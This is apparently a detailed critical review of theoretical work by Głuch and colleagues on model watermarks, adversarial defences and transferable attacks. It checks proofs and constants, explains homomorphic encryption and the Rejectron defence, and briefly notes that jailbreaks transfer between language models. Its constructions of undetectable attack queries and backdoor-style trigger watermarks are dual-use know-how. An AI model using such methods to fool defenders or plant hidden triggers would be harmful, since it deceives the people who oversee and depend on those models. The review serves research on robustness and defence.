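3. He runs the near-optimal strategy on f and x, as if f were a watermarked model he had stolen, and gets answers y and a bit b.
4. He flags the queries if b = 1, or if y and f(x) disagree on more than 3ε of them.

The proof of soundness turns any successful attacker into a player of the game. Suppose the attacker makes f err on more than a 7ε fraction of the queries and Bob doesn't flag them. Bob's answers y differ from f's on at most a 3ε fraction, so they err on more than 4ε, and b is 0. In the game, this is a planted round that Bob loses. If this happened with probability above 11/24, an Alice who trained f by the same method and then ran the attacker would limit Bob's payoff to at most 0.781, which contradicts the game's value of at least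 0.792.

For completeness, consider an Alice who trains an honest model and plants nothing. When Bob wins an ordinary round against her, his answers are good and b is 0. Both f and y are then nearly right, so they agree and the defence stays quiet. If it stayed quiet less than 13/24 of the time, Bob's payoff would be below

1/48 + 1/2 + ½ · 13/24 = 19/24,

which is again a contradiction.

Two details in the printed proof need correcting, but the result stands. A model with error ε may by chance get somewhat more than an ε fraction of a particular list wrong, so f and y can differ by more than 3ε even though both are good. Raising the limit to 5ε allows for this, and soundness still holds because 7ε − 5ε = 2ε.

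The second detail is that the proof treats the strategies as exactly optimal, but they may miss the optimum by η. With η = 1/32, that loss eliminates the gap between 13/24 and 11/24, leaving a defence no better than random guessing. Taking η = 1/1000 instead changes the probabilities by only a few thousandths and makes the circuits larger by a constant factor.

### A low value gives a watermark or an attack

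Now suppose the value is below 19/24. Alice's near-optimal strategy has at most S gates and, again ignoring η, keeps the payoff of every Bob with T gates below 19/24. Her model f must then be accurate with probability p of at least 10/24, because a Bob who copies f's answers and tosses a coin gets about 1 − p/2.

The proof then argues that Alice's queries are unremovable. If a thief answered them correctly with probability above 19/24, he could play the game without ever raising the alarm and exceed its value. This step has a gap, because the payoff also depends on how he answers ordinary data. If Alice's model f is wrong on every planted query, a thief who always gives the opposite of f's answer gets them all right. In the game, he would fail on ordinary data and his payoff would be about one half, so a low game value doesn't rule him out.

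Alice can counter this thief by sending ordinary data half of the time, as Głuch and colleagues have her do in a separate construction for classes of bounded VC dimension. The thief's chance of answering well is then an average over the same two cases as in the game, and is at most 19/24. However, half of her tests then contain no planted queries, and a thief passes those by using the stolen model unchanged.

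The mixing also fixes a problem with the constants for undetectable queries. If Bob could tell planted queries from ordinary ones with a success rate above 19/24, he could copy f's answers, set b accordingly and beat the value. His success rate is therefore at most 19/24, an advantage of 7/24 over guessing. The formal definition uses the gap, which is twice the advantage, and allows at most 19/48, so the proved bound of 7/12 is too large. If half of Alice's lists are ordinary anyway, the gap halves to 7/24, which is within the limit.

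The remaining requirement is uniqueness, which means that someone who trains independently with Alice's budget can answer her queries. If some circuit of size S answers them with error at most 2ε at least 21/24 of the time, Alice has a watermark. If no circuit does, every model of up to S gates has error above 2ε with probability above 3/24. Alice can then discard her model and send only the queries, which form a transferable attack.

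The formal theorem states that circuits of size S both err on the attack's queries and can't recognise them, but the proof supports only the first claim. Every Bob with S gates errs, because uniqueness has failed for all of them. The argument that Bob can't recognise the queries comes from the game, which contains only Bobs with T gates. A Bob with between T and S gates will answer badly but may notice that something is wrong. The proof therefore establishes an attack that defeats all models up to size S and is undetectable to circuits of about √S / log S gates.

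The two outcomes of a low value, a watermark and a transferable attack, are similar. Unremovability covers every Bob with fewer than T gates, including those who ignore the stolen model and train their own, so Alice's watermark queries also attack every independently trained model of that size. The two outcomes differ only in whether somebody with the larger budget could answer the queries.

### How weak the constants are

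The table gives the probabilities in the formal theorem. A party "passes" Alice's test if it gets at most a 2ε fraction of her queries wrong.

| Result | Budget of the party that has it | Opponents covered | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | S | Thieves below about √S / log S | Model is accurate: at least 42%. Independent developer passes: at least 87.5%. Thief passes: at most 79%. |
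| Defence | O(S) | Attackers below about √S / log S | Model is accurate: at least 98%. Ordinary data gets through: at least 54%. Serious attack gets through: at most 46%. |
| Transferable attack | S | Models up to S; undetectability proved only up to about √S / log S | Model errs on more than 2ε of the queries: at least 12.5%. |

A defender who ignored the queries and tossed a coin would let through half of the ordinary data and half of the attacks. With the guaranteed defence, these two rates differ by 1/12. In many cryptographic settings, repetition can turn a small advantage into a large one, but here the probabilities also cover the random choice of the task. For example, a defence that works perfectly for one task in twelve and tosses a coin for the other eleven lets ordinary data through with probability 1/12 + 11/24 = 13/24 and attacks with probability 11/24. These are exactly the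 constants in the theorem, yet repeating this defence would not improve it on the eleven tasks where it tosses a coin.

The watermark would be poor evidence in court. A thief fails the test at least 20.8 per cent of the time, and an innocent developer fails it up to 12.5 per cent of the time. If half of all suspects are thieves, a failed test might raise the probability of guilt from 50 per cent to only 62.5 per cent. Alice's own model may also be inaccurate more than half the time.

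The requirements for a transferable attack are loose enough that an easily detected attack can meet them. Suppose the labels of inputs that never occur in ordinary data are random, and Alice sends a list of such inputs one time in four and ordinary data otherwise. Every model errs on about half of each list of these inputs, so the attack succeeds 25 per cent of the time, twice the rate the theorem requires. Anyone can recognise these lists, but sending them a quarter of the time changes the probability of any verdict by at most 25 percentage points, and the definition allows 39.6.

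Moving the dividing line doesn't solve the problem. The defence does better than random guessing only once the line is a little above 3/4. At 0.95, the defence would let through about 86 per cent of ordinary data and 14 per cent of attacks, but a thief could then escape the watermark 95 per cent of the time.

The formal theorem also guarantees one of its three outcomes only "with frequency 1/3". The proof treats each input length n separately, so the outcome may change from one length to the next. A task might have a watermark for 1,000-bit inputs, a defence for 1,001 bits and an attack for 1,002. Since each length has at least one of the three, Głuch and colleagues conclude that the same one exists for at least a third of all lengths.

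Even this doesn't quite follow under the paper's definition of frequency, which requires the share of lengths up to n with a given outcome to stay at or above one third, apart from arbitrarily small shortfalls, once n is large. For example, watermarks might exist only for lengths 1 to 10, defences only from 11 to 1,000, attacks only from 1,001 to a million, and so on in turn, with each block far longer than everything before it. The share of each outcome would then repeatedly drop close to zero. The proof does show that for some outcome the share reaches one third infinitely often. For a company whose inputs have one fixed length, the useful result is the separate statement about each n, though it doesn't specify which of the three outcomes applies.

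### At least one, and possibly several

The theorem doesn't prove that neither watermarks nor defences exist in the third case, although the project page *Watermarks, Adversarial Defenses & Transferable Attacks* describes it that way. When uniqueness fails, the proof covers only one near-optimal strategy for Alice, and a different strategy might still give her a watermark.

A task with a transferable attack might also have a defence. The defender in the theorem only has to withstand attackers with about T gates, while the transferable attack may use S gates, so a task could have both if producing the attack takes more than T gates. The error limits also allow both. When ε is 1 per cent, queries that make every model err on 3 per cent of them count as an attack, but a defender may let them through because it only has to guard against error rates above 7 per cent.

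Some tasks may also have both a defence and a watermark. Głuch and colleagues prove that classes of bounded VC dimension have defences against all attackers and that some of these classes also have watermarks against fast thieves, though with different budgets from those in the main theorem.

### Does a defender need the square of the attacker's budget?

The theorem gives no lower bound on the computation a defence needs. It therefore doesn't imply the rule of thumb that Głuch and colleagues draw from it, that a defender needs about T² computation to withstand attackers limited to T. When the VC dimension is bounded, a polynomial amount of computation is enough even against attackers with unlimited time.

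The theorem guarantees a defence with a budget of about T² (with logarithmic factors and large constants) only if the value of the game is high. Someone who fails to build a defence with that budget can't conclude that the task has a watermark, because a transferable attack is also possible. To be sure that a defence exists, one would have to rule out both a watermark and a transferable attack.

The proof supports a more symmetrical rule, in which the task determines whether the defender or the attacker benefits from a squared budget. If the value is high, a defender with about T² gates can withstand attackers with T gates, within the limits set by the constants. If it is low, an attacker with about T² gates can produce queries that defeat models with T gates.

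To determine which of the three a task has, we would need the value of the game, and the proof gives no practical way to compute it over so many circuits. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and using iterative algorithms that start with a few strategies for each side and keep adding good replies. This search could also produce a usable watermark, defence or attack. But its estimate of the value would hold only for the kinds of strategy it had tried, so a different kind of attack could break an apparent defence.

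The theorem leaves open whether some learnable tasks have a transferable attack but neither a watermark nor a defence. To show that such tasks exist, Głuch and colleagues construct one with encrypted inputs.

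## An attack that defeats every comparable model

A question that every model gets wrong should be easy to spot. Suppose a model that reads road signs misreads 1 per cent of ordinary photographs but 10 per cent of an attacker's. The attacker's photographs must differ from ordinary ones somehow, perhaps by being darker or more blurred, and the defender could look for that difference. He can't detect the attack by counting errors, because that requires the correct labels, and if he had those he wouldn't need a model.

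A transferable attack is therefore possible only if the defender can neither work out the right answers nor see what makes the questions hard. Głuch and colleagues prevent both by encrypting some of the questions. But a task counts only if a model can learn it, so the model must be able to answer questions it can't decrypt.

### Answering a question without reading it

Fully homomorphic encryption lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. It consists of four algorithms:

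1. KeyGen draws a public key and a secret key.
2. Enc uses the public key and fresh randomness to turn a bit into a ciphertext.
3. Dec uses the secret key to turn a ciphertext back into a bit.
4. Eval takes the public key, a circuit C and encryptions of the bits x₁, …, xₙ, and returns an encryption of C(x₁, …, xₙ).

Eval doesn't use the secret key, so whoever runs it learns neither the inputs nor the result. Its output must stay within a fixed length, however large C is. Otherwise Eval could return the ciphertexts with a copy of C, and Dec would have to decrypt the inputs and run C on them.

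The scheme is secure if no efficient adversary with the public key can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 with more than a negligible advantage. Enc has to be randomized because, if each bit had only one ciphertext, an adversary could encrypt both bits and compare the results with the ciphertext it was given.

A toy scheme shows how such a computation can work. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. Encrypting a bit means adding it to a small even number and a random multiple of 101. For example, 1 might become 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714, and 0 might become 4 × 101 + 4 = 408. Decrypting means dividing by 101 and reading an odd remainder as 1 and an even one as 0. The sum of the two ciphertexts is 1,122, which leaves a remainder of 11 and so decrypts to 1, the exclusive or of 1 and 0. Their product is 291,312, which leaves a remainder of 28 and so decrypts to 0, the AND of 1 and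 0.

These two operations are enough to build any circuit. However, multiplying ciphertexts also multiplies their remainders (7 × 4 = 28), and decryption becomes unreliable once the result exceeds 101. The toy scheme therefore supports only a few multiplications. It also has no public key, and its numbers are far too small to be secure.

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed homomorphic encryption in 1978, and Craig Gentry built the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009. Głuch and colleagues use a later levelled scheme by Brakerski, Gentry and Vaikuntanathan, which supports circuits up to a depth fixed in advance. Its security depends on a lattice problem being hard to solve.

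### Points near a hidden line

The artificial task has 2ⁿ evenly spaced points on a circle and a hidden line through the centre in a random direction. Points on one side have the label +1 and points on the other side have −1. Formally,

h_w(x) = sgn(⟨w, x⟩),

where w is a random unit vector at right angles to the line. Half of the examples show a random point and its label in the clear. The other half show an encrypted point and its encrypted label. Every example includes the public key, but neither party has the secret key.

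This task is easy to learn. A learner picks a line that separates the two labels in the unencrypted examples. With on the order of 1/ε examples, the line's error is at most ε with high probability. When the learner gets an encrypted point, it runs its classifier inside Eval and returns an encryption of the label.

The attacker starts in the same way:

1. She draws 900/ε examples and keeps the clear ones.
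2. She finds a line consistent with their labels.
3. For each query, she tosses a fair coin. On heads she sends a uniformly random point in the clear. On tails she picks a random point close to her line, encrypts it and sends the ciphertext.

The defender receives unencrypted points spread evenly around the circle and about as many ciphertexts as usual. Only the contents of the ciphertexts have changed, and the encryption hides those. He could use Eval to compute whether an encrypted point lies near his own line, but the result would also be encrypted.

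The attacker takes her encrypted points from two short arcs, one at each end of her line, which together cover about 4ε of the circle. Suppose ε is 1 per cent, so the arcs cover 4 per cent of the circle, and the defender's line mislabels 0.4 per cent of it. The mislabelled points all lie next to the true line, within the arcs, so he mislabels about 10 per cent of the encrypted queries, or 5 per cent of all queries, compared with 0.4 per cent of ordinary data.

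In general, a defender with error e on ordinary data has error e/(8ε) under attack, as long as e is small enough for his mistakes to fit inside the arcs. The attack succeeds when this exceeds 2ε, that is, when e exceeds 16ε². The attacker therefore needs to know the line only to within an error of about ε, while the defender needs to know it to within about ε², which takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. This difference lets the attacker defeat a defender who has more computing power than she does.

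The defender doesn't have to use a line, so the proof also has to cover every other way of answering. If he could answer well on points in the arcs, a learner could combine those answers with clear examples, which determine the labels everywhere else. The learner would then have a more accurate classifier than the defender's number of examples allows.

That last limit is too strong in the printed proof. According to the proof, a learner with K examples achieves an error of 1/(2K) or less at most 3 per cent of the time, but a learner who puts the line midway between the nearest examples does so about 63 per cent of the time. That learner's error falls below about 1/(66K) only 3 per cent of the time. The theorem probably still holds, because the defender's budget is measured in gates, and reading each example precisely enough takes dozens of gates.

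### Why the task needs both kinds of data

If all the data were unencrypted, the defender would notice the attack at once because, with ε at 1 per cent, about half of the attacker's queries would fall in the two arcs, compared with about 4 per cent of ordinary points.

If all the data were encrypted, the attacker could still use Eval to train and run a classifier, but the line it found would be encrypted too. Głuch and colleagues conclude that she couldn't produce encrypted points near the line, because she wouldn't know where it was. A possible exception is that she could use Eval to run a program that finds the line and outputs a nearby point, which would give her an encryption of the point without telling her where it is. Whether the defender could recognise that encryption as the product of a computation depends on the scheme, and the program might be too deep for a levelled scheme. The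 clear half makes the construction simpler, but another construction might not need it.

### How large the two parties are

The formal theorem applies when 1/ε lies between two polynomials in the security parameter. In that range, an attacker with 10³/ε^1.3 gates can send 16/ε queries that defeat every defender with at most 1/(100ε²) gates. Each such defender's error exceeds 2ε with probability at least 0.9, and it has only a negligible advantage in recognising the attack.

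The attacker is the cheaper party only if

10³/ε^1.3 < 1/(100ε²), or ε^0.7 < 10⁻⁵,

which means that ε must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸. The attacker's size is also the number of gates with which Głuch and colleagues prove the task learnable. For larger values of ε, the proof doesn't show that a defender within the budget could learn the task at all, so his mistakes may not mean much.

The proof also assumes that an encrypted point takes at most about ε^−0.2 bits. The table shows what the formulas give for three values of ε.

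| ε | Attacker's gates | Defender's gates | Queries | Longest encrypted point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 160,000 | 6 bits |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 1.6 billion | 40 bits |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁹ | 10³⁸ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 10,000 bits |

At ε = 10⁻⁸ the defender has four times as many gates as the attacker, but no 40-bit ciphertext is secure. Even a 10,000-bit ciphertext lowers ε to 10⁻²⁰, where both the attacker and the defender would be too large to build. The theorem shows that a smaller attacker can win in principle, but its constants can't be used to predict how a real system would behave.

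The damage is also slight. The attack uses 16/ε queries and succeeds if the defender gets more than 32 wrong. By the proof's estimate, he gets at least 56 wrong on average. At ε = 10⁻⁸, that is 56 out of 1.6 billion. The damage is severe only against a defender who knows the line much less well than the attacker, who can then use narrower arcs and make the defender err on up to half of the encrypted queries.

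### One question with many correct answers

The circle task was meant to show that the main theorem needs its third option, but it isn't a classification task in the theorem's sense. The theorem assumes one correct label per input, whereas an encrypted query has many correct answers because each label has many ciphertexts. The proof needs this assumption because the defender treats a disagreement between two answers as a sign that one of them is wrong, but two different encryptions of +1 disagree as strings even though both are correct.

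The circle task therefore does not settle whether every learnable classification task has a watermark or a defence. There is also a gap in the error rates, because the proof guarantees an error of only about 3.5ε, while a defence is allowed to ignore errors of up to 7ε.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, fills most of this gap with a much simpler task. The task uses standard public-key encryption, which has only KeyGen, Enc and Dec. An ordinary input consists of a public key, a random bit y and an encryption of y. The correct label is the encrypted bit, so a model can label every ordinary input correctly by copying the unencrypted y.

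The attacker sends the public key, a random bit y′ and an encryption of a second, independent random bit y. The correct label is still the encrypted bit, but y′ now gives no information about it. A model that copies y′ is wrong half the time. Any efficient defender that did noticeably better, or could tell when the two bits differed, would break the encryption. The attack raises the error from zero to 50 per cent, requires only one encryption per query, and works against every efficient defender, however much larger than the attacker. An efficient defence for this task is therefore possible only if the attackers are too small to encrypt a bit.

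Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss can also add such a weakness to any classification task. For road signs, they would attach the public key and an encrypted 0 to every photograph, and define the task so that the correct label flips if the encrypted bit is 1. Ordinary photographs keep their labels because their encrypted bit is always 0. The attacker attaches an encryption of a random bit instead, and no efficient model can determine whether to flip its answer.

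These two tasks are artificial in a way the circle task is not, because their attacks use inputs that never occur in ordinary data, whereas points near the line do occur, though rarely. The correct label for a visible 0 with an encrypted 1 is therefore purely a matter of definition, and an engineer might reasonably say that a model can't be wrong about an input that has no meaning outside the attack. The constructions prove that a classification task can have a transferable attack, but they give little reason to expect one for photographs alone.

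### What an attack implies about the task

All these tasks use cryptography, and Głuch and colleagues prove that something like it is unavoidable. If a task has a transferable attack and the attacker is no larger than the defenders, then the task yields an EFID pair. This is a pair of distributions that are efficiently samplable, statistically far apart and computationally indistinguishable. The usual measure of statistical distance is the total variation,

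Δ(D⁰, D¹) = ½ Σₓ |D⁰(x) − D¹(x)|,

which is the largest gap that any test, however slow, can achieve between its probabilities of saying "yes" to the two distributions.

Here D⁰ is the distribution of a list of q ordinary inputs, and D¹ is the distribution of the attacker's list of q queries. The attacker samples efficiently from D¹, and the defenders can't tell the two distributions apart because her queries are undetectable. The proof uses a test that has the correct labels to show that the distributions are far apart. The test trains a model, runs it on the list and reports an attack if the model's error exceeds 2ε.

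Let p be the probability that training gives an accurate model, and let c be the probability that the attack succeeds. The test reports an attack on D¹ with probability at least c, and on D⁰ with probability at most 1 − p + e^(−εq/3). The last term covers an accurate model that has bad luck on a particular list. The total variation is therefore at least

p + c − 1 − e^(−εq/3).

Głuch and colleagues state half this value, but the argument supports the full value. In the circle task, p and c are both at least 0.9 and q is 16/ε, so the distance is at least 0.79 out of a possible 1. The condition on the attacker's size ensures that the attack also defeats the test's own model. In the circle task, that condition again requires ε to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

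So no such attack exists for a computationally easy task. The attacker's queries differ greatly from ordinary data, and the defender fails to detect the difference only because it lacks computing power or correct labels.

Goldreich (1990) proves in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability* that EFID pairs exist if and only if pseudorandom generators do. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, and cryptographers can build encryption from it. A transferable attack does not necessarily yield a pseudorandom generator, because Goldreich's construction needs programs that sample both distributions from coin flips alone, and the samplers here also draw examples from the task. For road signs, those examples come from cameras, and there may be no efficient program that generates them with the right distribution.

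This obstacle doesn't arise for the circle task, because a program can sample the keys, the line and the points by itself. But that construction already assumes secure public-key encryption, which implies pseudorandom generators. The indistinguishability also holds only against circuits up to one fixed size, whereas the standard definition requires it against circuits of every polynomial size.

### Transfer between trained networks

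Long before these constructions, researchers had noticed that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) ranks this transfer as easiest between networks with the same architecture but different training data, harder between networks with different architectures, and hardest between networks trained for different tasks. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of transfer across tasks, between a model that divides an image into regions and one that detects objects.

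Transfer is useful to an attacker who can't inspect her target. She trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples against it and sends them to the target. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes much of the interest in transfer to this use. Researchers have attacked real image-recognition systems this way, and have found that jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its own rules, also transfer.

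*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) reports one explanation, which is that different models learn similar boundaries between classes. The circle task is an extreme case because every accurate model must have its boundary in nearly the same place. The attacker can therefore train her own model and use it to find where the others are likely to be wrong.

However, ordinary adversarial examples transfer much less completely than the attacks in the theorem. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* cites a large study in which examples aimed at a particular wrong label didn't transfer between architectures. Adversarial training also weakens transfer. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), attacks transferred less well between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones, and widening the adversarially trained networks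 reduced transfer further. Tramèr and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that adversarial examples transfer between any two accurate models with low adversarial robustness, but also found a counterexample.

These experiments also test only part of the definition. They show that an attack fools the models tested, whereas a transferable attack has to fool every model within a budget, including models nobody has built. A picture that fools several networks may still be easy for a detector to recognise, so a high transfer rate is not evidence that the queries are undetectable.

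Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss ask when the existence of an attack on each model implies that a single attack works on all of them. For classification, they prove that one party's quadratic advantage in size is enough. If a circuit with √S/(4 log S) gates can learn the task, and its models are no larger than S gates, then there is a transferable attack of size O(S) against all defenders with far fewer than √S gates, a defence of size O(S) against all attackers with far fewer than √S gates, or both. A watermark is not a separate option, because its queries already serve as an attack on the same defenders.

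Their definition of a defence is looser than the earlier one, since it only requires the defender to flag attacks and ordinary data at different rates. The constants are still weak. In one version of the result, the attack makes every small defender err on at least 10 per cent of queries and changes the defender's flagging rate by at most 1 percentage point. The alternative is a defence that either errs on at most 25 per cent of an attacker's queries or flags them at a rate that differs from its rate on ordinary data by at least 0.005 percentage points. A defender would need hundreds of millions of queries to measure such a small difference reliably.

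## Which tasks admit a defence, a watermark or both

The defences in the general theorems do only slightly better than chance. A defender can do much better, regardless of the attacker's computing power, when the correct labelling belongs to a class of bounded VC dimension. Głuch and colleagues prove this using Rejectron, an algorithm from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020). They also describe a task of bounded VC dimension that is supposed to have a backdoor watermark as well. The defence holds under some conditions that are easy to overlook, but the watermark example fails at the sizes they give.

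### Rejecting what the training data leaves open

A learner picks one classifier that fits its training examples, but usually many others in the class fit them equally well. The correct classifier is among those that fit, so an attacker can make the model err only on inputs where they disagree. Rejectron searches the submitted queries for such inputs, so it needs the whole batch before it answers any of them.

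It starts with n labelled examples, a batch of n queries and a tolerance ε:

1. Find a classifier f in the class that fits all the examples.
2. Among the other classifiers that fit all the examples, find the rival that disagrees with f on as many of the remaining queries as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which it differs from f and go back to step 2.
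4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining queries with f.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

In one example, a threshold classifier has a true cut-off of 0.5, and the nearest training examples are 0.497, labelled 0, and 0.503, labelled 1. The learner's classifier, f, sets its cut-off at 0.503, so it mislabels everything between 0.5 and 0.503. An attacker puts 100 of her 1,000 queries in that range. Another classifier, with a cut-off just above 0.497, fits the training examples equally well and disagrees with f on all 100, so Rejectron rejects them. An ordinary batch of 1,000 would have about six queries between 0.497 and 0.503, where the two classifiers disagree.

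Rejectron rejects inputs only when a single other classifier that fits the training data disagrees with f on a large share of the batch. A simpler rule would reject every input on which any two such classifiers disagree, but for some classes of classifiers this would reject everything outside the training set.

The correct labelling h fits the examples, so it is one of the possible rivals. When Rejectron stops, the remaining queries on which any one rival disagrees with f make up at most a share ε of the batch. Because h is a rival, f mislabels at most that share. This bound does not depend on where the queries came from, so it holds even if the attacker has read f and every training example.

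### Why ordinary data gets through

Rejecting every input would also avoid errors, so the harder part is showing that Rejectron accepts most ordinary data. The proof relies on Rejectron never rejecting a training example, because every rival agrees with f on the training examples.

Suppose the rejected region contains k of n fresh ordinary inputs and none of the n training examples. Both sets come from the same distribution, so we can pair each training example with a fresh input and swap each pair with probability 1/2 without changing the joint distribution. The chance that the swaps leave all k rejected inputs among the fresh ones is at most 2^−k.

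The attacker's batch influences which region Rejectron rejects, so the proof has to cover every region she could provoke. A region depends on f and at most T rivals, where T is the number of rounds. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most about (2n)^d ways, which leaves at most about (2n)^(d(T+1)) regions. Multiplying this by 2^−k gives the lemma in *Beyond Perturbations*. With probability at least 1 − δ, no region that spares all the training examples contains more than a share

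(1/n) · (d(T + 1) log 2n + log(1/δ))

of the fresh inputs, with logarithms to base 2. A smaller tolerance allows more rounds and therefore more rejections. Balancing the two gives the tolerance

ε* = √((2d/n) log 2n) + (1/n) log(1/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and the fresh inputs, this setting ensures that, for every possible batch, f answers at most a fraction ε* of the batch wrongly and Rejectron would reject at most a fraction ε* of the fresh inputs. When these bounds hold, an attacker cannot find a batch that violates either one, however long she searches, because they cover all batches at once.

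*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) treats the fresh inputs as the real queries and the batch as those queries after an attacker has tampered with some of them. The queries she leaves alone are among the fresh inputs, so Rejectron rejects few of them, and she can't use it to shut out honest users in her batch.

### From rejections to an alarm

In Głuch and colleagues' definition, the defender can't decline single queries, so they turn the number of rejections into his one-bit verdict on the whole batch:

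1. The defender draws N = d log²(d)/ε³ labelled examples, finds a classifier f that fits them and sends f to the attacker.
2. He receives a batch of N queries and runs the rest of Rejectron with tolerance ε*.
3. He raises the alarm if Rejectron rejects more than a share (2/3)ε of the batch.

This N makes ε* at most ε/2 once ε is small enough. (Threshold classifiers need a different formula, because they have d = 1, which makes the logarithm and therefore N zero.) Rejectron then rejects at most ε/2 of the queries in an ordinary batch, and the alarm does not go off with probability at least 1 − ε. If the alarm does not go off on an attacker's batch, Rejectron has rejected at most 2ε/3 of its queries. Even if f is wrong on all the rejected queries and on another ε/2 of the rest, its error is at most 7ε/6, well below the 7ε that the definition allows.

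For d = 10 and ε = 1 per cent, N is about 110 million and ε* is 0.22 per cent. Rejectron runs for fewer than 450 rounds, and the alarm sounds at about 736,000 rejections. If it doesn't sound, f has erred on at most 0.9 per cent of the queries. The formula gives a larger N than necessary here, since about 20 million examples would already bring ε* down to half of ε.

An alarm means that the batch contains unusually many queries whose labels the training data doesn't determine. This doesn't prove that anyone is attacking, because a camera that starts taking pictures at night could set off the alarm too. The one-bit version also gives up the protection for honest users, because the alarm applies to everyone's queries in the batch.

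### What the lemma takes for granted

The lemma gives the defender a budget polynomial in the VC dimension and 1/ε. This assumes he has an efficient empirical risk minimiser, a procedure that finds the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on a given list of labelled examples. The informal statement omits this assumption.

Finding a rival to f is harder than finding f, which takes only a classifier that fits all the training examples, and the defender knows that one exists. Rejectron scores each classifier c by taking the share of the batch made up of remaining queries on which c disagrees with f, then subtracting n + 1 times the share of training examples on which they disagree. One disagreement on the training examples lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, while disagreements on the batch can raise it by at most 1, so the best rival fits all the training examples. To find it, the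 defender repeats each training example n + 1 times, adds the remaining queries with the opposite of f's labels, and runs the minimiser on the combined list. Usually no classifier fits the whole list, so the defender needs the one with the fewest errors.

For classifiers that separate two labels with a flat boundary, the first problem is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. The second is NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow. An efficient training method is therefore not enough to run this defence.

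A task can have a low VC dimension and still have labels that are hard to compute. The task of reading an encrypted bit has only one correct labelling, so its VC dimension is 0, yet no efficient defender withstands an attacker who can encrypt. Głuch and colleagues say their defence rules out transferable attacks on tasks of bounded VC dimension, but this holds only where finding and evaluating the best classifier is feasible.

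Two further conditions limit the defence in practice. First, the correct labelling must lie exactly in the class, with no mislabelled examples. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* notes that with noisy labels the weight of n + 1 should be lower, so that a rival may contradict some of the training data. Second, the batch must be as large as the training set, so the lemma does not cover an attacker who sends only 50 queries, which is roughly the number used in the watermark example.

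### A register of stolen cards

In that example, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to N, all equally likely, where N is now 100d². Exactly d of them, chosen at random, are positive. The VC dimension is d, because a labelling in the class can make any d points positive but never d + 1.

With d = 10⁶, N is 10¹⁴. One can think of all 14-digit card numbers, a million of which are stolen. Alice sells a classifier that says whether a card is stolen, and wants to recognise copies. She proceeds as follows:

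1. She draws on the order of d/ε random cards with their correct labels.
2. From the stolen cards in her sample, she picks about 1/ε at random as triggers and relabels them "clean".
3. She trains a classifier f that fits the altered sample.
4. To test a suspect, she tosses a coin and sends either the triggers or equally many random cards.

The random cards defeat a thief who simply gives the opposite of f's answers.

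The lemma covers values of ε between 10,000/d and 1/8, so ε = 0.02 is allowed. Alice then needs 50 triggers, and a suspect passes with at most two wrong answers. Only one card in 100 million is stolen. A sample of exactly d/ε, or 50 million cards, would contain half a stolen card on average, so the hidden constant has to be about 200, which brings the sample to 10 billion cards. Alice can then expect about 100 stolen cards and use 50 of them.

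The thief, Bob, has a budget of d/100, or 10,000 gates. Reading f and the 50 queries, at 47 bits per card number, takes about half of that. The triggers look like random cards to him, because the stolen cards have no pattern and f labels the triggers clean, as it does nearly every other card. He can't tell which kind of list he has received, so he passes about half the time whatever he does. Correctness, unremovability and undetectable queries all hold.

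The proof relies on the stolen cards being chosen at random, and the lemma in the 2024 version of the paper states that they are. The formal statement in the January 2026 revision instead allows any way of choosing the labelling from the class, including a fixed labelling that could be built into Bob's circuit.

### The competitor who fails the test

To prove uniqueness, Głuch and colleagues argue that because a competitor's independently trained model has an error of at most ε and the triggers are a random set of points, the model should get at most a fraction 2ε of them wrong. They put the probability of this at 98 per cent or more.

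The triggers look random only to someone who doesn't know which cards are stolen. All of them are stolen, and a model's accuracy on random cards is almost no evidence of its accuracy on stolen ones. Suppose a competitor draws his own 10 billion cards. Each trigger is among them with probability 10¹⁰/10¹⁴, or one in 10,000, so he has seen an average of 0.005 triggers out of 50, and he needs to get 48 right. If his model calls unfamiliar cards clean, as any sensible model would, it will almost certainly get all 50 wrong.

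He could call unfamiliar cards stolen, but then he would fail on the random lists. In 99.5 per cent of trigger tests he has seen none of the cards, which leaves him in the same position as Bob. He passes about half the time, and nobody with Alice's budget can do noticeably better. So uniqueness is false at the published sizes, and there is no watermark.

Alice has a transferable attack, which makes every model trained on up to 10 billion cards fail about half the time, whether or not the model's owner ever saw f. The answers stay hidden without encryption because nobody within the budget has seen enough cards.

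The example has another weakness, which a more careful proof of uniqueness wouldn't remove. A classifier that calls every card clean has an error of

d/N = 1/(100d) = 10⁻⁸,

two million times smaller than the target of 0.02. It needs no data and hardly any gates. Głuch and colleagues write that the thief can't learn a low-error classifier within his budget, but he can use this one. He has no reason to steal Alice's model, and a company that honestly sold the constant classifier would fail her test on every list of triggers.

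The revised paper keeps the same uniqueness argument, and in the abstract published at NeurIPS, Głuch and colleagues still claim that watermarks exist for some tasks of bounded VC dimension. Their proof therefore doesn't establish that a defence and a watermark can exist for the same task. It is still true that they can, and the card register can serve as an example if the budgets and the target error are changed.

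### The same task with other budgets

The target error ε must be low enough that the constant classifier exceeds it. If ε is 10⁻⁹, an accurate model can be wrong on at most 100,000 of the 10¹⁴ cards, so it must correctly identify at least 900,000 of the million stolen ones. Over 50 queries, an error rate of 2ε amounts to far less than one wrong answer, so a suspect passes only by answering all 50 correctly.

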